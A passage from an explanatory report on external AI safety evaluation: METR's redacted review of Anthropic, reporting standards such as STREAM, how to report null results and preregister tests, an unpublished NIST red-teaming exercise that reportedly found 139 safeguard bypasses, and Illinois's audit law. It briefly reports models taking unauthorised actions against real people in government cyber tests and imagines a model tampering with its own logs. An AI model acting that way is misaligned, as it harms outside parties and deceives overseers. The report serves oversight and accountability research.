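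METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together. Seeing that evidence could therefore make some readers less certain. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it was allowed to publish only part of its argument, and that the full case is stronger, which may be true.

### Redaction rights and their use

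METR's other reviews from 2026 show that a company's right to remove material is a poor guide to how much it removes.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it had marked. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under much more restrictive terms, which let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

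| METR's publication | What METR examined | Anthropic's rights | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, October 20 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | To redact any part or veto publication | No redactions |
| Review of the automated research section, November 5 | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | To redact non-public information | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
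| Assessment of acceleration, November 5 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | To redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had less to redact. They worked only from a report that Anthropic had already written, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. The November team saw how fast the company was moving and what might be driving it, which competitors would want to know. Judged by the number of redactions, the lightweight review would seem more open than the assessment, although the assessment gave the public far more new information.

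A veto can affect a review even if the company doesn't use it, because the reviewers know about it while they write. Jurkovic and colleagues' disclosure is therefore useful even though nothing was missing from their review. They also say their conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing the text. Without that statement, a review with "no redactions" could be one they had toned down beforehand.

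METR's right to describe the redactions in November followed an approach to risk assessment that it had published on October 14. In it, METR called for timely publication and for openness about redactions and limits on access, as Reuters reported. But the two November documents do not test the narrower redaction rights that Anthropic announced the next day for METR's embedded team, because the assessment began before that arrangement and was separate from it. The new terms would get a better test if METR's embedded team examined the same question and more of the evidence survived.

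### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

He also accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that an explanation of exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

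The roadmap argument is strongest for information about methods. If a particular use of AI had made Anthropic's training much more efficient, publishing it as evidence that AI development was accelerating would let competitors copy it, which would accelerate development further. The argument is weaker for estimates of how fast Anthropic is progressing. A more precise estimate might encourage competitors to invest more, but it wouldn't tell them how to catch up. Yet the redactions also limited how detailed METR's estimates could be.

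McCandlish's two reasons would also justify removing much of the same material, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. A company that cared only about its commercial position could make many of the same redactions and offer the same explanation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, which gave it more reason than usual to consider how investors and competitors would read the assessment. Readers can't verify McCandlish's safety argument from the redacted text, though none of this shows that it was insincere. METR's description of the redactions is the best check they have.

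McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". The analysis would include the company's position on its Responsible Scaling Policy and new steps to strengthen safety and security. The position on the policy matters most here, because stating it would require Anthropic to respond directly to METR's verdict on the threshold.

### What METR added

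METR's headline number was close to what Anthropic had already published. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card about six weeks earlier, and 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. Even so, the assessment surprised many specialists. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The evaluators changed their minds, which is some evidence that they weren't looking to confirm what they already believed.

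The more important addition was the judgement on the threshold. Before November, the public had only Anthropic's statement that its models had not reached it. METR's review came twelve weeks after that statement, and Anthropic finished training two more models in between. An outside review of a company that doubles its pace therefore needs to appear quickly, or it will mainly cover models the company has already replaced.

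Outside criticism can also improve later reports if readers can see what changed. In its May review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as negative. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. When Anthropic prepared to revise the report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original because it described the report as METR had first received it. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would not have seen the mistakes that Anthropic corrected.

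Readers still have to trust METR almost completely on the 80% attributed to AI and the apparent lack of obstacles. They have reasons to, since METR is funded by donations, doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, and criticised the company that had given it access. But it also uses AI companies' models for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and relies on Anthropic's goodwill for further access. Even an evaluator with no such ties could misread evidence that its own staff interpret in different ways.

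A second group of evaluators could read the unredacted 100 pages and say whether they agreed with METR, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat checked the auditors' readings. This would test METR's judgement without publishing Anthropic's methods. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which the US Congress would subpoena Anthropic. He thinks members should want to see the full assessment and whatever else the company knows about its progress.

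## What a write-up should contain: the STREAM standard and later proposals

METR gave readers a list of the important evidence missing from its assessment of Anthropic. Readers of most evaluation reports have to notice the gaps themselves, which is easier if they know what a complete report would contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a report should contain when it covers tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

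STREAM applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The researchers who wrote it started from a checklist that one of them had written earlier, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Several of the researchers work for METR or SecureBio, which have a professional interest in fuller reports.

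The standard covers only the quality of reporting. A badly designed test can meet every criterion if the report gives enough detail for readers to see the test's flaws, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### The 28 criteria

Each criterion has a minimum and some further requirements. A report earns one point for meeting the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point for the minimum alone, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts. For example, if a benchmark's creators published experts' scores in a paper, the developer has to repeat them in its own report.

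The table gives examples from each group. "Elicitation" means trying to draw out a model's full abilities, for instance by giving it tools, better instructions or several attempts.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of the minimum | Examples of what full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model, how, and which ability the test measures | The scores that would show the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the evaluators chose them before the test |
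| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the form of the answers, the grading instructions and who or what did the grading | How graders settled disagreements, and a statistic for how often they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were on and the elicitation methods | Details of the prompts, the limits on computing time and the effort spent on getting around safeguards |
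| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score with a measure of uncertainty, and results under other test conditions or a statement that there were none | The number of runs behind each figure |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the same test, their qualifications and their scores, or why no people took it | How the evaluators recruited and motivated them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it and whether anyone disagreed | Whether the evaluators had registered this interpretation beforehand, and roughly how long the team had to consider the results before release |

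No single test normally has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to AI graders, and the baseline criteria are divided in a similar way. A test with an AI grader and a human baseline has to meet 23. McCaslin and colleagues do not think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report that gets less than full marks, but they still award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

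Meeting some of the criteria would tell readers much more than a score does. For the criterion on disagreements, the sample text describes an invented company where three of eight safety staff disputed a risk rating. It summarises what each of them argued, how an outside panel voted and what the chief executive decided. A company can earn half a point by stating only whether there were notable disagreements, but even that would tell readers whether the published conclusion was contested.

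The criteria for AI graders are less thorough. A developer must name the grading model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another AI grader. For full credit, the developer must also give a statistic for their agreement or explain why there was no comparison. Aldane's biased grader would easily meet these criteria, because it has 98% agreement with people despite its leniency towards models in its own family.

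### Details that are too dangerous to publish

STREAM requires at least one sample question and answer from each test, but the developer can redact the dangerous parts. One invented sample, a question about modifying a pathogen, omits the names and about 600 words of laboratory steps. It still gives the length of the missing text and places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers can see how demanding the test is without learning how to do the work.

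A developer can also omit sensitive information entirely without losing credit, but it must give the information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and say in the report that it has done so. The independent party then supplies a statement about the omitted information for publication.

This gives readers more than a note that something is missing, because someone other than the developer has seen the missing material. An assessment that the methods "were at least as strong as any we know of" would help a reader interpret a low score. Confirming only that "we received a description of the methods" would reassure nobody. McCaslin and colleagues do not say what the statement must cover or set a test of independence, so a friendly consultant could in principle write it.

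### What STREAM does about selective testing

McCaslin and colleagues count it as selective testing when a developer reports results only for a model with its safeguards on. They also mention the private variants on Chatbot Arena and comparisons with competitors' outdated scores, and worry that similar practices could spread to safety tests.

Their main remedy is to make evaluators state what they did not do. Evaluators must report whether the tested version was the one released, which safeguards were active and whether anyone tried to bypass them. They must also give results under other important conditions, such as without safeguards or with extra tools, or state that nobody ran those tests. A company that ran them and wants to hide the results then has to publish a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing.

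The remedy does not cover discarded runs, because full credit requires a developer to state only how many runs the published statistics are based on. If Aldane discarded a first batch of 1,000 runs and published a second batch of the same size, it could truthfully report 1,000 runs and lose no points.

A company can also leave out whole tests without losing marks, because graders score only the evaluations that appear in its report. Dropping a badly documented test would even improve its marks. The criterion on conclusions gives some protection, because full credit requires a description of any other important evidence, but the company decides which evidence was important. The sample text for this criterion mentions internal tests of 12 scenarios that the company could not report in detail.

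Other requirements apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one. A future version of the standard could solve much of this problem by requiring developers to state how many evaluations and runs they started, finished and reported, and to explain each difference.

### Two proposals with similar names

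In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a much shorter document for general-purpose models. They reviewed 68 papers and sorted the complaints about evaluation reports into three groups: readers can't reproduce the results, can't find or understand them, or can't hold anyone to account for them. Their card lists the types of input and the languages tested, then gives each result with its benchmark, scoring method and style of prompt. It also has space for outside risk assessments and footnotes.

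The researchers filled in sample cards from what developers had published. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has "N.A" in every safety field and for the scoring method of 6 of the 11 capability results. A reader can't tell whether Alibaba ran no safety tests or ran some and did not publish them. Separate entries for "not tested" and "not published" would make a short card more useful, although only the developer could fill them in correctly.

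Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards goes further than STREAM by asking every developer to provide a form for challenging its claims, name the team that must respond, and publish deadlines for decisions. If the challenger is right, the developer should correct the report or test again. An outsider who repeated Aldane's test and found twice the failure rate could then submit the evidence through the form.

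*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate project with a similar name. It is a public database with a website that gathers published results and shows what information is missing from each. For example, a reader without technical training might see a score with a plain statement that nobody has documented how the evaluators prompted the model. The researchers based the design on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run evaluations or use them in their work.

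Ghosh and colleagues argue that developers seldom adopt forms they have to fill in by hand, so their software collects what is already public and can't recover what nobody published. They deliberately leave pilot runs and commitments made before a test to other kinds of record. Every field in their database is optional, so their column in the table below shows what the database can hold, while the columns for the other two proposals show what a developer has to report.

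| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable findings | Partly: results and conclusions for each test in the report, but no list of all tests | Partly: fields for safety results and outside assessments, which can stay empty | Only those already published |
| Discarded runs | No | No | No |
| Null results | Partly: what a low score would rule out | No special treatment | No special treatment |
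| Conflicts of interest | Partly: the employers of test designers and graders | Partly: the name of any outside evaluator | Partly: whether the result came from the developer, an outsider or both |
| Preregistration | Whether it took place | No | Optional link |

None of the three would require Aldane to disclose its abandoned first batch. All three are also weaker on conflicts of interest than AEF-1, which covers payment and other ties to the developer.

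### How much developers report now

In June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues counted 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that 98.2% of them had results reported by only one party.

For 180 pairs, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The researchers checked whether each entry included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Most tests have two: the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum length of the output. Tests of AI agents need three more. On average, the developers' entries included 0.0% of these settings and the outsiders' included 16.6%.

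The 98.2% mainly reflects how seldom evaluators repeat each other's tests. It is not the share of developers' claims that nobody has checked, because in most of these pairs the only source was an outsider. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Of 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 87% came from outsiders.

Software converted the output of common testing programs into database entries, other software copied results from leaderboards, and volunteers contributed more. If a developer's score appears only in a system card that nobody has entered, the database shows one source for a pair that has two.

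The database also has to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In random samples of 200 names each, it identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. An error can split a pair with two sources into two pairs with one source each. But even if such errors had hidden half of the pairs with several sources, the true share of those pairs would be below 4%, so repetition would still be rare.

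The figure of 0.0% is less reliable, because the researchers count a setting as missing if it isn't in the database, even if the developer published it in a system card. Testing programs record their settings automatically, so outsiders who use these programs can pass the settings on with the scores. A developer's score copied from a table would usually come without its settings. Some of the gap between developers and outsiders may therefore come from how the results were collected.

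Ghosh and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the patterns reflect the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is true, but different sources might give a different answer. The outsiders' 16.6% is also poor, so the comparison is better evidence of a general problem than of how much worse developers are.

Another of their headline figures is that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or 3 of 28 fields. This low median mostly reflects detailed descriptions that are missing from the database but that the benchmarks' creators may have published elsewhere. The database had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%.

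The database gives more convincing evidence of why the settings matter. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored the same model with the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% of the scale. Three organisations gave GPT-5 scores between 84.7% and 98.9% on MATH-500, a mathematics test. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether such a gap comes from a different method, a mistake or a favourable choice of runs.

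A fairer measure of developers' reporting would require people to read a random sample of system cards and grade them with STREAM. This would take longer, but the graders would not count a published setting as missing just because nobody had copied it.

### How to report a null result

Suppose Aldane wants to know whether its model could give untrained people dangerous laboratory skills. It runs an uplift study, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without the model and compare the two groups' success. Aldane then reports in its system card that "no significant uplift was found."

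This sentence means only that chance could explain the difference between the groups. It would be true of a trial with 40 people in each group, in which 30% succeeded with the model and 20% without it. The 95% interval for the uplift would run from −9 to 29 percentage points, so the model might be useless or very dangerous. The sentence would also be true of a trial with 1,000 people in each group and success rates of 21% and 20%. That interval would run from −3 to 5 points, so any uplift would probably be small.

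Readers also need to know the smallest effect that the trial was likely to detect. With *n* people in each group and success rates of *p*₁ without the model and *p*₂ with it:

Smallest detectable uplift ≈ 2.8 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*)

The factor of 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of the calculated size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. With 40 people in each group and a 20% success rate without the model, that uplift is about 28 points. If the true uplift were 15 points, Aldane's trial would miss it about two times in three.

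A full entry for the smaller trial could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model help people without laboratory training complete a harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon? |
| Plan | The evaluators gave it to a government institute on March 2, before they recruited anyone. Aldane agreed to add safeguards if the trial could not rule out an uplift of 30 points. |
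| Runs | One pilot with 6 people, to set the time limit, and one main trial with 84. There were no other trials of this question. |
| Result | 12 of 40 people succeeded with the model (30%) and 8 of 40 without it (20%). The uplift was 10 points, with a 95% interval from −9 to 29. |
| Smallest detectable uplift | 28 points, with an 80% chance of detection |
| Elicitation | The safety filters were off. Both groups had two hours of training in AI tools. Two engineers spent three weeks improving the model's instructions and tools, and participants used it for 11 hours on average. |
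| Exclusions | Four people. Two in the group without the model used AI at home, and two in the other group left early. If the first two count as failures and the other two as successes, the uplift is 14 points, with an interval from −4 to 33. |
| Graders | Two biologists who did not know which participants had used the model. They agreed on 77 of 80 results (κ = 0.90), and a third biologist decided the rest. |
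| Interests | Aldane paid the evaluator a fixed fee. One grader advised Aldane in 2024. |
| Approval | The evaluator's director approved the text. Aldane removed the name of one chemical, which does not affect the conclusion, and had no power to stop publication. |
| Conclusion | The trial did not demonstrate an uplift. It cannot rule out one of 20 points or, depending on the exclusions, one of 30. |

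The original sentence is still true, but a regulator would now draw a different conclusion from it. The main interval barely excludes the 30-point uplift at which Aldane had promised to act, and whether it does so depends on how the analysis handles four people. A reader who saw only the final analysis of 80 people would not know that.

The entry on elicitation shows whether the model had a fair chance to help. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies, and many said participants often used the AI less than expected. Some participants may not realise, for example, that they can upload photographs of an experiment and ask what went wrong. If Aldane's participants had hardly used the model, the trial would have shown little about what a determined criminal could do with it.

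The interviewees also explained how a trial can go wrong in the group that is supposed to work without AI. Participants in that group may use AI after hours or get advice from participants who have it, and even an ordinary web search can now return text written by AI. Each of these makes the two groups more alike and a null result more likely. Training only the group with the model can cause the opposite error, because the training may teach some biology as well as how to use AI.

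STREAM's 28 criteria do not fully cover uplift studies. In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on reporting these studies, including that a report should state clearly what the study had the statistical power to detect. For further guidance, they refer evaluators to medical guidelines, such as SPIRIT for trial plans and CONSORT for trial results. The entries above on other trials, payment and approval go beyond STREAM's criteria, but they would expose an abandoned trial or a company veto.

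A null result from an automated test needs the same treatment, and the arithmetic is simpler. If Aldane's model never tampers with its log in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or three failures a day for a customer who gives the model 1,000 tasks a day. Because Aldane's 1,000 runs repeat only 200 tasks, the limit should be higher.

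### Preregistering an AI evaluation

Aldane's entry would mean less if the company had chosen the 30-point threshold after seeing an interval that ended at 29. To meet STREAM's minimum, a report must describe the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the evaluators preregistered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that says it did not preregister can still get full credit, so the standard encourages preregistration without requiring it.

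In the sample registration, a fictional developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions. These include beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The registration is useful because the institutes can later count how many conditions the model met, which they couldn't do if the developer had only promised to "consider all the evidence."

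Preregistration appears to be rare. Ghosh and colleagues' database has a field for a preregistration link, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. But the field is specific to the new platform, and most of the database comes from older sources that do not supply this link, so an empty field does not prove that nobody registered a plan. The researchers hope to connect the database to PREP-Eval, a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations.

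AI evaluations are easier to register dishonestly than drug trials. A drug company would struggle to treat hundreds of patients secretly, but Aldane could run its log test in an afternoon, look at the results and then register a plan to suit them. The plan's date is more convincing if an outside evaluator wrote the plan before receiving the model. Aldane could also register ten plans and report on only one, so a register should show every plan and whether its results have been published.

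Publishing a plan can reveal too much, especially if it contains test questions. The evaluator could instead file the plan with a government institute or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but anyone who later sees the plan can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it. The hash doesn't help if the evaluator never releases the plan.

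Some changes after registration are reasonable, because software breaks and new evidence appears. McCaslin and colleagues accept that evaluators may revise an interpretation if they acknowledge the change. In Aldane's case, the report would give the original threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, so readers could decide whether to believe that reason.

### Objections to detailed reports

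Publishing the details of a dangerous-capability test could help people misuse the model, for example by revealing which laboratory step it explains well or which trick gets past its safeguards. This risk justifies withholding some of the answers and elicitation methods, as STREAM allows. The number of runs, the uncertainty interval, the graders' qualifications and the name of the person who approved the text would not help anyone make a weapon, so the risk is a poor reason to withhold them. They are often what a reader most needs to judge a null result.

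If test questions leak, a model that has seen the answers in training will score too well. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as one of the most discussed threats to benchmarks and admit that their database does not yet record it in a structured way. STREAM's requirement for one sample question adds little to the risk. In a 48-question test, as in one of STREAM's examples, memorising one question can raise the score by at most about two percentage points, and the evaluators can drop that question from future tests. However, a representative sample shows developers what kind of question to train for, so the evaluators may need to replace the rest of the test sooner.

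A company may also learn to write complete reports about weak tests, since a precise description of an easy test can still earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues did make it harder to earn points with empty phrases. They ask for specific facts, such as the qualifications of the people who wrote an answer key, because a vague question about how the test was developed would invite a vague reply. They also had five people grade two recent reports using a draft of the standard, and clarified it in response to their feedback.

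Ghosh and colleagues worry that developers will present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. Their database therefore gives no letter grades or pass mark, though they admit that leaving these out can't fully prevent this misunderstanding. STREAM does produce a score, which makes reports easier to compare but also to advertise. Anyone who publishes the score should include a separate judgement of the test itself beside it.

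The last complaint is that the standard adds work for safety teams, who often finish their reports under pressure just before a release. McCaslin and colleagues reply that evaluators already know most of what the standard requires and can often meet a criterion in a few sentences. They also provide a three-page template. Information that applies to several tests needs to appear only once, and outside evaluators can write the parts about their own work.

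This is a good answer as far as writing goes, but better evidence can be expensive. If Aldane wanted an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 10 points, it would need about 290 people in each group instead of 40. STREAM does not require the larger trial, so Aldane can keep the small one and report in one sentence that it could reliably detect only an uplift of about 28 points or more.

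## Governments: unpublished tests and required audits

A report that meets every STREAM criterion is of no use to the public unless it is published, and governments as well as developers can withhold reports. In October 2024, testers at an exercise organised with the US government reportedly found 139 ways to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. Two years later, their full report still does not seem to have been published.

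### The exercise in Arlington

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security, in Arlington, Virginia. Red-teamers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Several of the researchers behind the paper work for Humane Intelligence, which organised the exercise with "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". Four developers applied to have their systems attacked. The organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 top scorers in an online contest that had enrolled 457 people, and divided them into two teams. The teams tried to make the systems produce harmful output in six categories of risk. They also judged how useful the categories were, as a test of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute.

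The results come from The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a Wired investigation. It reports that NIST was the government partner and that about 40 researchers tested systems including Meta's Llama, an avatar generator and a security product. Some systems gave out personal data or helped with cyberattacks, and Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in certain languages. Some of NIST's own risk categories were reportedly too vague to use.

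The organisers' account establishes that the exercise took place. One participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group wrote a report that "was never published". The figure of 139 and NIST's role as partner come from Wired, as Kennedy and colleagues mention neither.

Several unnamed sources told Wired that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The participant only hints at this by noting that it was January 2025. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

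The political explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. A former NIST employee told Wired that it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under President Biden. The agency also had its own reason to hesitate, because the report criticised NIST's guidance. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration called for this kind of red-teaming, although it also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from the guidance.

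NIST did publish a report on the pilot programme that included the online contest. The tasks there were milder. Red-teamers tried to make one application reveal the plots of television series, another break dietary rules and a third invent travel information. NIST (2025) gives the number of broken rules its reviewers found and calls the applications A, B and C in its example scores. Publishing the milder study is consistent with the political explanation, but also with an objection from the companies whose products the Arlington report would have named.

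There is no sign that any of the four developers could veto publication, so the case shows that an evaluator can be independent of developers and still fail to publish. A government agency answers to superiors and has its own budget and policies to protect. Company representatives attended the exercise and presumably learned about the flaws in their own systems, but other companies with similar systems did not, and neither did any of the companies' customers. Outsiders also can't judge the 139 findings without knowing how many attacks the testers tried, how serious the results were and how many of the flaws the developers have since fixed.

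### What governments tested and disclosed in 2026

Government evaluators sometimes publish embarrassing results. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The disclosure also reflected badly on the institute, which had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

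But the institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to "a top British AI safety institute". Semafor names neither the model nor the institute, though the description fits the AI Security Institute. On the same day, Anthropic promised wide-ranging access to another institute, which had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents. Anthropic was choosing its evaluator. Any voluntary system lets a company do this, even if it means turning down a government evaluator.

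The United States has its own voluntary system, which the leading companies accepted at a White House meeting in August. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published the rules. Nolan learned from reports and an unnamed source that the rules cover closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. According to the same sources, nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". President Trump's order in June had already allowed officials to classify the benchmarking process that determines which models are covered.

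Secrecy is reasonable for the details of dangerous tests but harder to justify for the definition of a covered model or the number of models reviewed. Without that information, the public can't tell whether officials who say nothing about a model found no problem, found an alarming one or never saw the model. The framework was still private on September 9, when Semafor reported that organisations from the left and the right had asked for it in a letter.

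### What Illinois will require

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

The law applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each developer must have an audit every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may come well after that date.

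The audit covers compliance with the law's main safety section. That section requires the developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. It also bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage because the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

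These duties could expose some omissions. Suppose Aldane's published plan includes a test of whether its model can escape control, and the company leaves a bad result out of its release report. An auditor who sees the internal records should report this as a breach. But the auditor has no duty to repeat the test, and Aldane writes the plan, so the company could include only easy tests and still comply fully. The audit may also miss informal tests outside the plan and failures that harm customers without threatening a catastrophe.

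The Illinois General Assembly left the choice of auditor to the developer, which also pays. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results. These rules forbid the crudest conflicts of interest but leave the one that Gujarat's auditors had, because a developer can replace a strict auditor the following year. If an auditor has a probability *r* of reappointment each year, then:

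Expected number of further audits = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

Suppose Aldane's auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each audit. If it is lenient, it has a 90% chance of reappointment each year and can expect nine more audits, compared with a 50% chance and one more audit if it is strict. Leniency therefore raises the auditor's expected profit by $1.6 million, even though no payment depends on a result.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The law mentions materials but not interviews. It protects safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but the auditor is not among the listed recipients. The Aldane engineer who remembers an unrecorded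 test could safely call the attorney general's hotline about a catastrophic danger, but she might hesitate to tell her company's auditor.

The lead auditor signs a report that must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, name the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest.

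Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so it can't suppress an unfavourable audit. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary agreements with an exit clause would let a company do so. However, the developer makes the redactions, and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law doesn't expressly give the auditor the right to tell readers that a redaction was unjustified, a right METR has at Anthropic.

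Even state officials are guaranteed only the redacted report. If they get the full version or the auditor's working papers another way, the public can't request them under the state's freedom of information law. Researchers were able to identify missing antidepressant trials partly because they could get the drug regulator's files through freedom of information requests.

A company that skips the audit, breaks its own safety plan or makes a misleading statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue, and the publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

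### How other laws compare

The rest of the Illinois law largely follows those of California and New York, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit is the main addition; neither of the other states requires one, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California passed two more laws in September 2026, summarised by Kalkar and colleagues, but these regulate the evaluators and do not require developers to hire them.

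| Law or code | Must developers have an outside evaluation? | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers every year from 2028 | Makes them publish a redacted audit report |
| California SB 53 | No | Makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
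| California SB 813 | No | Lets the state designate evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | No | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | In some circumstances | Calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators |

The European code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. A company and its evaluator can therefore follow the code and still disagree about whether a week with the model is enough.

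Illinois and California have each adopted half of an audit system. Illinois requires audits, but Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that its law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. They think accounting firms can check a company against a written standard but will struggle to combine this with expertise in AI, while specialist laboratories have that expertise but test models instead of auditing compliance. Both writers help run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain from the new profession they call for. They also overstate the law's restrictions when they suggest that it bars evaluators with research ties to a developer, because it forbids financial interests and not every research tie is one.

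A federal law could replace the state's requirements. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict, including its audits. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

None of these enacted laws stops a developer from choosing and paying its own evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Two proposals would put a fund between the developer and the evaluator.

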